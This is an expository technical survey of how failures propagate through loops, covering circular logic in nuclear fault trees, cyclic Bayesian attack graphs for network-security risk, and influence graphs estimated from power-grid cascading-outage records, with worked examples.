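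Two loops involving the same machine can need different treatments. *Characteristics of a Circular Logic and Its Treatment* (Lim, Han and Yang, 2007) describes two loops around a backup diesel generator in the model of Ulchin 3 and 4, a pair of South Korean reactors. In the first, the generator's control system needs electricity to send the starting signal, which it can get from a battery or from a distribution board that the generator itself feeds. The board has no power until the generator runs, so a dead battery is enough to prevent a start. In the second, the generator powers the fans that cool its room, but it can start without them.

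A simplified equation shows why neither starting point works for both loops. Let G be the failure of the generator, g its own faults, d a dead battery, m a fault in the distribution board and f a fault in the fans. Then

G = g + d·(m + G) + (f + G).

The least fixed point is g + d·m + f, which wrongly requires both the board and the battery to have faults of their own. In the greatest fixed point, the generator always fails. Replacing the first G on the right with "true" and the second with "false" gives the correct list, g + d + f, which is a fixed point between the other two. An analyst therefore has to know what each machine was doing when the accident began, and Lim and colleagues acknowledge that this can be hard to establish in a complex sequence.

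Jung and colleagues treat a similar loop the same way. During a station blackout, a diesel generator needs direct current from a battery or a battery charger to start, but the charger has no power until a generator is running. They remove the charger from the fault tree and keep the battery. They advise analysts to fix such loops by hand before using loop-breaking software. If the software treated the charger as working, it would omit battery failure from the cut sets and make the plant look safer than it is.

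A system that was running at first may have to start again later. Porotsky (2016), in *Analytic Methods to Calculate Fault Trees with Loops*, proves that starting with everything working gives the one correct answer if failures are permanent and the fault tree contains only AND and OR gates, or gates built from them, such as two-out-of-three.

The proof fails once repairs are allowed, as Porotsky shows with a two-system example, and the same is true of the CANDU equations. Suppose the power backup is out and a service water pump fails, so all four systems go down. After a crew repairs the pump, the backup is the only remaining fault. In the least fixed point every system is running, but in fact all four are still down because they need one another to restart. A plant that had lost only its backup would have the same list of faults but be running normally. The least fixed point therefore gives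 the chance that a running plant loses power, but it can't be used to calculate how long the power stays off.

### The deletion rule

Yang and colleagues also developed an analytical method that needs no repeated passes. The program expands the tree from the top and keeps a record of the systems on the current route. If a system comes up again on its own route, the program deletes the term that contains it. For electric power, this works as follows:

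- E expands to e + b·W.
- On the route E–W, W expands to w + I, because E is already on the route.
- On the route E–W–I, I expands to i + C for the same reason.
- On the route E–W–I–C, C expands to c alone, because the other three systems are all on the route.

Putting these results together gives E = e + b·(w + i + c), the same answer as the iteration.

For a running plant, the deletion loses nothing because a route that leads back to the same failure adds no new cause, as in the shop's cooling loop. That route can only produce combinations that aren't minimal, such as b·e.

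The deletion is valid only on the route where it occurs. On the route above, C expands to c, but cooling water can also fail through e, w or i. The plant's feedwater system needs cooling water when its own backup is out, so the feedwater tree must include those faults. A program that stored c as the result for cooling water and used it everywhere would omit them.

Han (2018), in *A top-down iteration algorithm for Monte Carlo method for probability estimation*, shows how large this kind of error can be. Han's program estimates the probability of the top event by sampling, and Han tested iteration, the deletion rule and a shortcut on eight fault trees with loops. The shortcut, which treats a returning part as working and reuses stored results, gave the wrong answer for two of the trees: 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ for one, and 7.7 × 10⁻⁷ instead of 5.9 × 10⁻⁹ for the other. Treating parts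 as working can only lower the result in a tree of AND and OR gates, so the second tree, whose result was too high, probably contained other kinds of gate.

Iteration and the deletion rule gave identical answers wherever both could finish. But the deletion rule recalculates a part on every route that reaches it, which is slow in a large tree. For the largest tree, with 49,231 gates, Han expected the deletion rule to take 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours, while iteration took 81 seconds.

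### Errors from breaking loops by hand

Yang and colleagues compared three methods on the CANDU model by estimating how often the core would be damaged after a small coolant leak or a general transient, a disturbance in the plant's normal operation. The iterative and analytical methods gave identical results. For the third method, they chose points where breaking the loops should have little effect and wrote new fault trees without loops.

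One of the cut sets from the exact methods consists of a general transient, loss of the power backup, a hardware fault in instrument air and failure of the emergency power supply. The manual method left the instrument air fault out of this cut set and two others that involve the emergency water supply. The omission makes core damage look more likely because fewer events are needed to cause it. With an invented value of 0.001 for the air fault, each of the three cut sets appears a thousand times as likely.

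These are the cut sets that would follow from E = e + b, the answer for a cold start. Yang and colleagues blame arbitrary breaks in general and don't trace the error to a particular gate. It could arise if an analyst places a simplified copy of the power system inside the tree for service water and lets the copy fail whenever its backup does. Loss of the backup then appears on both sides of an AND gate, once directly and once as the reason that service water failed, so a single fault satisfies a gate that should require two.

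The error also changed the ranking of the plant's parts. Analysts often rank faults by Fussell-Vesely importance, the share of the total risk that comes from cut sets containing a given fault. The manual results understated the importance of the power hardware and overstated that of the power backup. Yang and colleagues used assumed failure rates, so they present the rankings as a warning rather than an exact analysis.

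With the invented values, power hardware accounts for 77 percent of the chance of losing power in the running plant, and the backup accounts for 23 percent. If E = e + b, those shares become 1 and 99 percent, and the importance of the instrument air fault falls from 8 percent to zero. The plant's staff might then take the air system out of service for maintenance, believing it couldn't affect electric power.

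Manual breaks can also hide failures. Porotsky repeats a counterexample to the method of Coles and Powers, in which a fault in system B stops C, which stops D, which stops A. The manual method reports that A is working. (The printed example has Db in place of Bb, the fault in B itself, and works only with Bb.)

### When a manual break is harmless

According to Yang and colleagues, an analyst breaking loops manually can safely remove an arrow if the same failure still reaches the same system by another route, without any additional faults. In the CANDU model, the arrows from power to cooling water, from power to air and from air to cooling water are redundant in this way. Loss of power stops service water, which stops cooling water, which stops air. Loss of air also stops service water and, through it, cooling water. Removing all three arrows breaks three of the five loops without changing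 any result for the running plant.

Two loops remain, one between power and service water and one through service water, cooling water and air. Breaking either loop at any point removes a cut set from at least one system, though it may leave the others intact. For example, an analyst concerned only with electric power failure can remove the arrow from power to service water, because a power failure can't be its own original cause. But the tree for service water would then omit the power hardware fault. Removing the arrow from service water to power instead gives the right results for the other three systems but understates the probability of a power failure by 23 percent.

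Breaking a loop at a dependency is also harmless if that dependency doesn't apply at the time being analysed. *Identifying and resolving circular logic in fault trees* (2013), a paper listed by Oak Ridge National Laboratory, describes a typical loop: system A needs system B to start, and B later needs A to keep running. An analyst can draw "B at start-up" and "B in long-term operation" as separate parts. The arrows then run from B at start-up to A, and from A to B in long-term operation, without forming a loop.

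The American standard for nuclear PSA requires analysts to resolve loops without making the results unnecessarily pessimistic or optimistic. Breaking a loop where the dependency looks weak may meet that requirement, but an analyst can't confirm this from the resulting fault tree alone. The tree doesn't show which cut sets were lost, and any false ones look the same as valid ones.

### Later methods and current practice

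Jung and colleagues counted 2,650 loops in the core damage tree for Ulchin 3 and 4. Analysts who break this many loops by hand may treat the same dependency differently in different places. Jung and Han (2005) warn in *Development of an analytical method to break logical loops* that this inconsistency could be a major source of uncertainty in the results. Their method first solves the loops among whole systems, then edits the detailed trees.

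*A recursive method for breaking complex logic loops in Boolean system models* (Vaurio, 2007) gives an iterative method that ends after a finite number of steps. It produces correct expressions for the intermediate gates as well as the top event, which avoids results that hold only on one route. *Method based on directed graph and binary decision diagram* (Yuan and Huifang, 2020) describes a method that needs no iteration. It represents the dependencies as a directed graph and uses a binary decision diagram to find the cut sets, which match those of earlier methods. It also handles non-linear loops, in which a system may fail only when two others fail together. *A graphical method for breaking logical loops based on multi-tree structure* (Yang, Miao and Li) presents a way to solve both linear and non-linear loops with a set of linked trees.

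Takeshi Matsuoka's methods account for how a loop was started. *An exact method for solving logical loops in reliability analysis* (Matsuoka, 2009) describes the systems with simultaneous equations. *Availability Analysis of a Loop Structured System* (Matsuoka, 2024) applies this approach to a household fuel cell. A battery starts the motor that pumps hydrogen to the cell, and the cell then powers the motor, so the cell appears on both sides of the equation for whether it works. Matsuoka solves this equation using the probability that the battery was working at startup. If the battery fails later, the cell keeps running.

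Matsuoka also calls the earlier recursive methods, including Vaurio's, approximate. He cites a counterexample from a 1997 paper, but according to Porotsky that example was an objection to breaking loops by hand. Porotsky's proof supports the recursive methods for systems that are already running and whose failures are permanent. Matsuoka's approach has a clearer advantage when a system starts during an accident. In *Evaluation of Plant Operational States with the Consideration of Loop Structures* (2015), he applies it to two cooling systems of a boiling water reactor during a station blackout and finds that their loops are important.

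Many analysts still combine software with breaking loops by hand. For the AP1000, a Westinghouse reactor design, *Identifying and resolving circular logic in fault trees* reports that the team created or modified about seventy support-system transfers, the links that bring one system's fault tree into another's. Software found the loops, and an analyst decided where to break them by mapping the dependencies. The analyst then used the software to check that each change removed the loops before the team added it to the plant model. Most of the loops followed familiar paths, such as those between cooling water and compressed air, or between diesel generators and the ventilation they power. Removing every loop lets the calculation finish, but it doesn't show that the cut sets are right.

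Choi's *Verification of Fault Tree Analysis Results Particularly in the Logical Loop Problems* describes a program that tests cut sets against the original fault tree, with its loops intact. It checks that each cut set causes the top event and that removing any one fault from the set prevents it. It then draws random combinations of faults to look for cut sets that the analysis missed. In an example with 84 gates, 26 of them on loops, automatic loop-breaking had produced 32,876 cut sets. All of them passed, and a billion random draws found none missing.

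The test took about four minutes on a desktop computer of the time, so it is practical at that size. But the program starts with every gate in the "not failed" state, which matches a running plant. It would reject the dead battery as a cut set for the standby diesel generator, even though a dead battery is enough to stop the generator from starting.

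## An attack graph with cycles: probabilities in a loop

In the nuclear equations, each system had either failed or was working, and applying the rules repeatedly to a working plant gave the right answer. The same procedure goes wrong when it passes probabilities around a loop. This problem often arises in computer security, where analysts estimate the chance that an intruder will reach each machine in a network.

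An attack graph is a propagation graph in which an arrow from A to B means that a compromised machine A could expose machine B. Software builds the graph from a scan that lists each machine's known weaknesses and the connections between machines. Defenders use the graph to decide what to fix first. Some attack graphs have one node per machine. More detailed ones resemble fault trees, with AND nodes for an intruder's steps and OR nodes for the states those steps can lead to.

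*Bayesian Attack Model for Dynamic Risk Assessment* (Aguessy, Bettan and colleagues, 2016) notes that attack graphs almost always contain loops, especially within a local network where any machine can reach any other. *Cyclic Bayesian Attack Graphs* (Matthews, Mace and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a small company where an intruder could enter through either the workstations or the web server, and each can expose the other.

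Even so, most methods assume there are no loops. Kordy and colleagues counted more than 30 ways of modeling attacks and defenses with DAGs by 2012. *A Bayesian Network Approach for Enhancing Security-Focused Decision Support Systems* (2026) still defines its model on a DAG. *AI-Based Vulnerability Assessment Capability and Cyber Attack Graph Analysis* (2026) extends an earlier method for acyclic graphs to a network with one loop, between a database server and an engineering workstation. Some of its measures count only the first time an attack enters or leaves a node.

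### Why a Bayesian network needs a DAG

Suppose an intruder has a 0.3 chance of compromising machine A directly and a 0.2 chance of doing the same to machine B. Each machine, once compromised, has a single 0.5 chance of passing the compromise to the other. These events are independent, and a compromised machine stays compromised.

A stays uncompromised if the intruder doesn't enter it directly, which has probability 0.7, and doesn't reach it from B, which has probability 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. The probability that A is compromised is therefore 1 − 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.37. For B it is 1 − 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.32.

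A Bayesian network stores a table for each node, giving its probabilities for every combination of states of the nodes that point to it. Here, A's chance of compromise is 0.3 if B is clean and 0.65 if B is compromised. B's chance is 0.2 if A is clean and 0.6 if A is compromised. In a DAG, multiplying one entry from each table gives the probability of a complete outcome, and these probabilities add up to 1 over all outcomes. If the graph has a loop, the products may not add up to 1.

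| Outcome | True probability | Product of table entries |
|---|---|---|
| Neither compromised | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Only A | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Only B | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.14 |

The extra 0.14 comes from an impossible case in which A is compromised only because of B, and B only because of A. The calculation gives this case a probability of (0.7 × 0.5) × (0.8 × 0.5), although no intruder has entered either machine.

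Rescaling the products to add up to 1 wouldn't help, because no set of outcome probabilities fits both tables. When B is compromised, A is also compromised in 0.25/0.32, or 78 percent, of cases. A's table gives 65 percent because it describes only B's effect on A, but in some of these cases A was compromised first. *On the Foundations of Cycles in Bayesian Networks* (Baier, Dubslaff and colleagues, 2023) shows that tables arranged in a loop may fit no distribution, exactly one or infinitely many. Infinitely many fit if, for example, two nodes always copy each other, because the probability can be split in any way between "both compromised" and "neither compromised".

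Analysts often delete an arrow to make the graph acyclic. Deleting the arrow from B to A lowers the result for A from 0.37 to 0.30 and leaves B at 0.32. Deleting the arrow from A to B instead lowers B to 0.20 and leaves A at 0.37. The first deletion lowers A because an intruder who starts at B can use that arrow to reach A. Analysts usually justify deleting an arrow by saying that an intruder gains nothing by returning to a machine they already control. That is true, but it applies to the arrow from B to A only if the intruder started at A.

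Matthews and colleagues distinguish three kinds of loop. Some can never start, because a step in the loop requires something that only its own success could provide. An analyst can delete these. Others have a single entrance, so the arrow leading back to it adds nothing to the probabilities. An analyst can safely delete that arrow too, but if a later scan finds a second entrance, the graph will be missing a real route. Loops with several entrances, such as the one between A and B, need all their arrows.

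### The echo in repeated updating

A natural way to keep both arrows is to start with the direct probabilities, 0.3 and 0.2, and update each machine from the other's latest value:

P(A) = 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 × P(B)
P(B) = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 × P(A)

The first update gives the exact values, 0.37 and 0.32. The second gives 0.412 and 0.348, and the values then settle at about 0.430 and 0.372.

The error in the second update is easier to see with 1,000 copies of the network. The intruder enters A directly in 300 of them. In the other 700, B is compromised in 140 and passes the compromise to A in 70, so A is compromised in 370 copies in total. The update instead applies B's overall rate of 32 percent to the 700 copies, which gives 224 compromises of B and 112 passed to A. That rate includes cases in which B was compromised through A, none of which are among the 700. The update therefore counts A's own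 compromise as a new threat to A and overstates the total by 42 copies.

The error is clearest if no intruder can enter B directly. A's true probability of compromise is then 0.3, since any attack that reaches A from B must have started at A, but the updates raise it to 0.364. The error can be much larger. If each machine has probability 0.01 of direct compromise and probability 0.9 of passing a compromise to the other, each machine's exact probability of compromise is 0.019, but the updates settle at 0.092, almost five times as high.

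*A message-passing approach for recurrent-state epidemic models on networks* (Shrestha, Scarpino and Moore, 2015) calls this the "echo chamber" effect. In its example, one of two neighbors starts with some chance of a permanent infection, and each can keep infecting the other. Treating the two as independent raises the first neighbor's calculated probability of infection to 1, although it should stay at its starting value. The paper's method avoids this by calculating a separate message for each direction of a link. The message from B to A includes only infections that B did not get from A. For machines A and B, the messages are the direct probabilities, 0.2 and 0.3, which give the exact answers.

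This stops echoes between neighbors but not around longer loops. *Recurrent Dynamic Message Passing with Loops for Epidemics on Networks* (2023) shows that an infection can still return to its source around a triangle. The error shrinks exponentially as the loop gets longer, so ignoring long loops is often acceptable.

### Listing every route

Aguessy and colleagues keep every arrow and instead split each node according to the route that led to it. "A, reached directly" and "A, reached through B" become separate nodes, and no route may visit the same machine twice. This produces a set of trees, one for each machine where an attack could start.

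This preserves the order of events, which is useful during an attack. An alert on one machine raises the probability of compromise for the machines before and after it on the same route.

The drawback of this method is that there can be too many routes. If ten machines can all reach one another, 986,410 routes that visit no machine twice end at each of them. Aguessy and colleagues therefore limit the number of steps in a tree, and the size of each tree can then grow as the number of machines raised to the power of that limit. The limit is three in their main example. On simulated networks of up to 70 machines with about 2,000 weaknesses, building the model and updating it after an attack took less than 90 seconds on a laptop.

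The limit cuts long routes out of the model's structure. They argue that this has little effect before any alert, because long routes are improbable. During an attack, it matters if sensors miss several steps in a row. The alerts before and after the gap may then fall in different trees, so the model doesn't combine them as evidence of one attack.

The method also counts only the most probable route to each machine, which gives 0.3 for A and 0.2 for B. Combining the two routes to A would give the correct 0.37, because they share no chance events. In larger networks, routes overlap, so combining them requires the corrections described for the bridge network. Counting only the most probable route can leave out most of the risk. For example, a machine with ten independent routes, each with probability 0.1, has a 65 percent chance of compromise, but the method would give 10 percent.

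### Counting each machine once

Matthews and colleagues analyze the cyclic graph directly. Their model randomly determines, once for each step, whether that step would succeed if attempted. The compromise then spreads from a clean network until nothing changes, as failures did in the nuclear plant example. A node's probability is its chance of being compromised at the end, so loops cause no ambiguity.

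To estimate that probability, their algorithm works back from a node through everything that could lead to it. Any node it reaches a second time contributes zero. Starting from A, it reaches B, whose other input is A, so it uses only B's direct probability of 0.2. This gives 0.37 for A, and the same procedure gives 0.32 for B.

The algorithm keeps all the arrows, so an analyst can add a newly discovered weakness without restoring a deleted route. It took 3 to 12 seconds on attack graphs of 1,053 to 2,341 nodes, from realistic networks of 10 to 15 machines. A simulated graph of 15,000 nodes, in which every node except the starting conditions was on a loop, took about 155 minutes. In these tests, loops increased the running time by up to about 75 percent.

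But the algorithm still treats the inputs of a node as independent, even when they share a cause. In a small part of the company network where two routes start from the same point and meet again, its formula gives a probability of 0.7795 instead of the exact 0.7104. On simulated graphs of 2 to 26 nodes without loops, the average error was 0.011. The error on larger graphs can't be checked this way because the exact calculation takes too long.

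The rule is also ambiguous. Matthews and colleagues say in one place that a node may contribute only once to a calculation, and in another that it may contribute only once to a path. If two inputs of an AND node both depend on the same machine, then under the first version that machine contributes zero the second time, which wrongly makes the AND node impossible to reach. The second version avoids this but may have to recalculate a machine for every route, like the deletion rule for fault trees. The stated limit on the running time, which grows with the square of the number of nodes, fits the first version better.

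The probabilities on the arrows are also rough. Matthews and colleagues take theirs from a standard severity score that rates how complex an attack is, assigning 0.71 to low complexity, 0.61 to medium and 0.35 to high. Replacing 0.5 with these values would put A's probability between 0.35 and 0.40, a range narrower than the echo error of 0.06.

### Unrolling the loop over time

An analyst can also draw a copy of every machine for each time step, with arrows only from one step to the next. The loop becomes a DAG because A can affect B only at a later step. This is called a dynamic Bayesian network. *Resilient Multi-Agent Target Localization and Tracking via BAG-Aware Mutual Information Maximization* (2026) models a network of sensing agents this way, so each agent's chance of compromise depends on the network's state one step earlier.

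The analyst has to decide what a transmission probability means over time. If the 0.5 applies afresh at every step, A's probability rises from 0.3 to 0.37, then 0.405, then 0.4225, and approaches 0.44. That limit is the chance that the intruder enters at least one machine directly, since with unlimited attempts the other will eventually follow, so the increase is not an echo. If each arrow gets only one chance, the model has to set the arrow's state once and use it at every step, and A's probability stays at 0.37.

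Unrolling preserves the order and timing of events, but turns loops into converging routes. A compromised machine A can affect its own later state in two ways, by staying compromised and through B. A program that carries only the separate probabilities of A and B from one step to the next treats these routes as independent, so it produces the same echo. It can avoid this by tracking the probability of every combination of states, but 20 machines have more than a million combinations. Sampling whole histories avoids storing all those probabilities, just as it avoided listing routes on the bridge.

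If each arrow has one chance to transmit a compromise and compromises are permanent, the spread ends after at most as many steps as there are machines. Matthews and colleagues prove a similar result for their model, but judge that the exact calculation on the unrolled graph requires too much computation. Baier and colleagues cite a robot sensor system that used a limited number of steps, where the loops contained only two nodes. They also warn that adding an artificial notion of time can give spurious results.

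### Long-run probabilities

Baier and colleagues continue the unrolling indefinitely and ask what share of the time the network spends in each state. They first choose a cutset, a set of nodes that includes at least one from every loop. The probabilities of these nodes' states at each step depend only on their states at the previous step, so the sequence of states is a Markov chain.

Repeated updating gave probabilities of 0.430 for A and 0.372 for B. These are wrong for a single permanent compromise, but they are the correct long-run probabilities in another situation. Suppose the owner restores both machines to a clean state every night without fixing their weaknesses, and a machine compromised today gives the intruder a 0.5 chance of entering the other tomorrow. A compromise of A on Monday can then reach B on Tuesday and return to A on Wednesday, and in the long run A is compromised on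 43 percent of days.

The choice of cutset doesn't affect these two figures, but it changes the chance that both machines are compromised together. That chance is 0.16 if the cutset contains both machines, 0.26 if it contains only A and 0.24 if it contains only B. With both in the cutset, each machine's state depends on the other's state the previous day. With only A, the compromise passes from A to B on the same day and returns to A the next. Baier and colleagues leave the analyst to choose the cutset based on knowledge of the system.

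The method always has at least one solution, and exactly one for each cutset if no probability in the tables is 0 or 1. It keeps all the dependencies, but the nodes in the cutset may match their tables only on average. The number of states in the Markov chain doubles with each node added to the cutset, so a small cutset requires much less computation. The results are theoretical and include no timings on real networks.

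### When a return route matters

When a failure is permanent and only its first arrival counts, a route that leads from a machine back to itself adds nothing to the probability that the machine fails. As with the deletion rule for fault trees, the analyst can ignore that route but must keep its arrows, because they can also carry failures that began elsewhere.

If machines recover but remain vulnerable, a failure can keep going by passing back to machines that have already recovered from it. *Relevance of backtracking paths in epidemic spreading on networks* (Castellano and Pastor-Satorras, 2018) studies infections that nodes can catch again after recovering. In a star-shaped network, the hub infects the outer nodes, recovers and then catches the infection back from them. With 100 outer nodes, the infection can persist for a long time once the transmission rate on each link exceeds a tenth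 of the recovery rate. Castellano and Pastor-Satorras then changed the rules so that a recovered node couldn't catch the infection back from a neighbor it had infected until another neighbor had reinfected it. On the star, the infection died out after a few steps.

This result limits the use of Shrestha and colleagues' remedy, which they designed for recoverable infections. Their method leaves out direct returns even when they are real. They acknowledge this, and in simulations on a small social network their method was usually more accurate than two alternatives. On 106 real networks, Castellano and Pastor-Satorras found that it predicted the threshold, the transmission rate at which an infection starts to persist, about as well as a theory that allows returns. The two differed in large simulated networks where a few hubs had far more links than most nodes. As these networks grew, the true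 threshold fell toward zero, while the method without returns could predict that it would level off.

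## Power blackouts: finding the propagation graph in outage records

In the nuclear and attack models, an analyst could look up which parts depended on which. A power grid's wiring diagram is a poor guide to how failures spread, because losing one line can overload another hundreds of kilometers away while the lines beside it keep working. Some engineers therefore use records of past failures, drawing an arrow from one line to another if the second tends to fail soon after the first.

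### Why a distant line can fail next

Power divides among all the routes between generators and customers, and more of it flows where the electrical resistance is lower. Grid operators usually can't choose which line it takes. When a line switches off, its share moves to the remaining routes almost at once.

Suppose a power station at W sends 120 megawatts to a city at E over two identical routes.

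```
        N1 ----- N2
       /           \
      W             E
       \           /
        S1 ----- S2
```

Each route carries 60 megawatts. If the line N1–N2 fails, its neighbors W–N1 and N2–E carry nothing, and all 120 megawatts flow along the southern route. If S1–S2 can carry only 100, it overloads and the city loses power, even though S1–S2 doesn't touch N1–N2. In the propagation graph, where each power line is a node, an arrow runs from N1–N2 to S1–S2 but not to W–N1 or N2–E. As with the shop's two servers, the arrow exists only when the load is high, so there is no arrow if the city needs only 90 megawatts.

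A line outage distribution factor is the share of a failed line's power that moves to another line. Here it is 1 for every southern line. In a real grid with many routes, most factors are small, but almost every line has some effect on every other. *Cascading Contingency Analysis of Modern Power Systems* (2026) therefore uses a threshold on these factors to decide which arrows to draw. A lower threshold gives more arrows and usually a higher risk estimate, so choosing the threshold is a structural truncation.

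The blackout of 14 August 2003 affected an area with about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003). It began with a few lines in northern Ohio. The Chamberlin–Harding line touched a tree and switched off at 3:05 p.m., which pushed more power onto other lines. Lines heat up and sag as they carry more power. The Hanna–Juniper line touched a tree at 3:32, followed by the Star–South Canton line at 3:41. Smaller lines then overloaded, and after the Sammis–Star line failed at about 4:06, the outages spread far beyond Ohio.

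*Obtaining Statistics of Cascading Line Outages Spreading in an Electric Transmission Network* (Dobson, Carreras and colleagues, 2015) measured how far failures jump, using 14 years of records from a North American utility with 614 lines. The records contain 2,426 cases in which one group of failures followed another in the same cascade. The same line failed again in 23 percent of these cases, a neighboring line failed in 17 percent, and the next failure was farther away in the other 60 percent. In half of all cases, the failure jumped more than 100 miles.

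*Diagnosis as Percolation on an Evidence Graph* (2026) ranks the lines of four grids by their position in the wiring, measured by how many of the shortest routes pass through them. High-ranking lines were still somewhat more likely to take part in cascades, but the rank of the first line to fail correlated only weakly with how much demand went unserved (−0.10 to 0.29).

A model can also use the grid's wiring as its graph and recalculate the power flow after each failure. *Foundation Models Meet Power Grid Topology for Cascade Prediction* (2026) does this with a fixed graph that links neighboring lines and a simulator that updates the load on every line. A distant overload then appears as a new value at that line's node instead of as an arrow from the failed line.

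### From records to arrows

*Cascading Power Outages Propagate Locally in an Influence Graph* (Hines, Dobson and Rezaei, 2015) calls a propagation graph estimated from outage records an influence graph. A failure that spreads to a distant part of the grid moves only one step in this graph. The method doesn't need a blueprint of the grid, so it can reveal routes that no blueprint shows. Failures among AI agents can also spread along undocumented routes.

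An analyst first groups the failures by time. Dobson and colleagues count a new cascade after any gap of an hour or more, because operators usually finish responding within an hour. Inside a cascade, a gap of more than a minute starts a new generation, because automatic protection usually acts within a minute. Reducing the one-hour cutoff to 30 minutes raised the number of cascades from 6,687 to 7,332 but changed the distance results only slightly.

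The next step is to count how often one failure follows another. *A Markovian influence graph formed from utility line outage data* (Zhou, Dobson and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with four invented cascades.

| Cascade | Generation 0 | Generation 1 | Generation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Line 1 | Line 3 | Line 2 |
| 2 | Line 2 | Lines 1 and 3 | None |
| 3 | Line 3 | Line 1 | None |
| 4 | Line 1 | None | None |

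Line 1 fails by itself three times. Line 3 follows once and the cascade stops twice, so the arrow from line 1 to line 3 has a transmission probability of 1/3. Line 3 fails by itself twice, followed once by line 2 and once by line 1, so the arrows from line 3 to lines 2 and 1 each have a probability of 1/2. Even this small graph has a loop, from line 1 to line 3 and back.

No cascade stopped at line 3, but two observations are too few to put the chance of stopping there at zero. Zhou and colleagues correct for this by moving each estimate toward the average for the whole grid, and they move it most when there are few observations. With the values they use for later generations, a line that failed twice without ending a cascade has an estimated 27 percent chance of ending the next one.

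Lines 1 and 3 failed simultaneously in the second cascade. If another line had failed next, either of them could have caused it, or the two together. Hines and colleagues divide the responsibility equally in such cases, so if two lines fail together and three follow, each of the two counts as having 1.5 successors. Zhou and colleagues instead make "lines 1 and 3 together" a separate node. This node can represent an overload that happens only when both lines are out, as in an AND gate. In theory 614 lines have 2⁶¹⁴ combinations, but the utility's records gave only 1,094 nodes.

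Hines and colleagues estimate separately how many failures follow the loss of line i, and which lines they affect. Let λ be the average number that follow, and g the share of them that strike line j. If exactly k failures follow, the chance that j is among them is 1 − (1 − g)ᵏ. They assume that k has a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of rare events. Averaging over k then gives a transmission probability of

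1 − e^(−λg).

If 0.8 failures follow on average and a quarter of them strike j, the probability is 1 − e^(−0.2), or 0.18.

They first applied this to a simulated grid with nine lines. The line between substations 2 and 4 averaged 3.78 successors, while every other line averaged fewer than 1. But no arrow led into this line because it never failed in response to another, so protecting it from overload would not have stopped any cascade. The best lines to strengthen were 2–5 and 4–5, because other failures could bring them down and each could then bring down as many as three more.

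### Strengthening the critical lines

Hines and colleagues ran a larger test on a model of the Polish grid at its winter peak, with 2,896 lines and transformers. They simulated the loss of every possible pair, about 4.2 million cases, and 3,170 of these led to at least one further failure. Cascades generated from the resulting influence graph had nearly the same range of sizes as the simulated ones, except for the very longest.

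They then calculated how many failures the grid would avoid if a given line became half as likely to fail in response to others. The calculation adds up the expected failures over all generations, so it can count a line twice if a cascade loops back to it. The same double counting inflated the probabilities in the attack graph. Here it makes the totals less reliable, though they may still rank the lines correctly.

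To check the ranking, Hines and colleagues doubled the capacity of the ten highest-ranked lines and reran the original simulator. Cascades of 50 or more failures became 94 percent less likely. The risk from blackouts that cut off at least 5 percent of demand fell by about 80 percent.

They also tried ten lines chosen by an existing method, which ranks lines by how heavily their loss would load the rest of the grid. For this comparison, they used the 614 pairs of initial failures that had led to at least ten further failures.

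| | Average demand lost (MW) | Average further failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before strengthening | 5,910 | 55.8 |
| Ten lines from the existing method | 3,682 | 42.5 |
| Ten lines from the influence graph | 1,324 | 14.1 |

This is good evidence that the arrows captured real effects within the simulator, because the simulator calculated the new power flows without using the influence graph. But the test covered only one grid and one pattern of demand.

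Zhou and colleagues built their influence graph from the utility's actual outages. They picked the ten lines most involved in the later stages of long cascades and assumed that upgrades would make each one 80 percent less likely to fail in response to other failures. The probability that a cascade would last ten or more generations fell by 45 percent, compared with an average of 11 percent for upgrading ten random lines. They calculated both figures with the same influence graph they had used to pick the lines, so the result is a prediction rather than an independent test.

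None of those ten lines was among the ten that most often failed first. Making the latter ten 80 percent less likely to fail first would reduce the number of cascades by 19 percent but do little to stop a cascade that had already begun.

*Real-Time Cascade Mitigation in Power Systems Using Influence Graph* (2025) aims to limit cascades as they happen. It improves the influence graph with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error.

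### How many failures follow from one

If only the number of failures matters, an analyst can use a branching process, which does not track which lines fail. In this model, each failure independently leads to a random number of failures in the next generation. The average of that number is the reproduction number, r.

One initial failure leads on average to r failures in the first generation, r² in the second and r³ in the third. If r is below 1, the average total, including the initial failure, is

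1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r).

We can also get this result without adding up the series. Let T be the average total. Each direct successor starts a cascade with the same average size, so T = 1 + rT, which gives T = 1/(1 − r). The average is 1.25 failures at r = 0.2 and 5 at r = 0.8. The same change in r has a larger effect when r is closer to 1. Lowering r from 0.3 to 0.2 prevents an average of 0.18 failures per cascade, while lowering it from 0.8 to 0.7 prevents 1.67.

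At r = 1, the generations don't shrink on average, so the sum has no limit. Above 1 they tend to grow, although a cascade can still die out early. With a Poisson distribution and r = 1.5, about 42 percent of cascades that start with one failure die out.

Even below the threshold, the average cascade size can hide rare disasters. Suppose 1,000 cascades contain 1,250 failures in total. There could be 750 cascades with one failure and 250 with two, or 999 with one failure and one with 251. Both cases give r = 0.2 and an average of 1.25 failures per cascade, but only the second includes a disaster.

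In a branching process, some large cascades are likely even if every failure has the same r. In the Polish model, r was 0.92 once a cascade was under way. At that value, a single failure has a 40 percent chance of causing no others. Hines and colleagues calculated that it has a 5 percent chance of starting a cascade of 50 or more. Strengthening the ten lines lowered r to 0.79. In the branching process, this reduces the average cascade from 12.5 failures to 4.8, the chance of 50 or more failures by 85 percent, and the chance of 100 or more by 96 percent.

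In blackouts in western North America from 1984 to 2006, the chance of losing more than a given amount of demand was roughly inversely proportional to that amount, so very large losses were less rare than one might expect. Dobson (2019) concludes in *Opportunities and challenges for probabilistic models of cascading line outages* that large blackouts pose a greater risk than medium ones.

### Estimates from utility records

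An analyst can estimate r from outage records the same way as from the shop's logbook. Ren and Dobson (2008), in *Using Transmission Line Outage Data to Estimate Cascading Failure Propagation*, studied about nine years of records from a grid with some 200 lines. Of 396 failures, 296 were in generation 0, so r was 100/396, or about 0.25. The distribution of cascade sizes from a branching process with this r was statistically consistent with the records.

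The model also needs less data than counting large cascades directly. Ren and Dobson found that estimating r from one year of records gave a more precise probability of cascades with more than five failures than counting such cascades over nine years. The comparison assumes that the analyst already knows how many lines tend to fail at the start.

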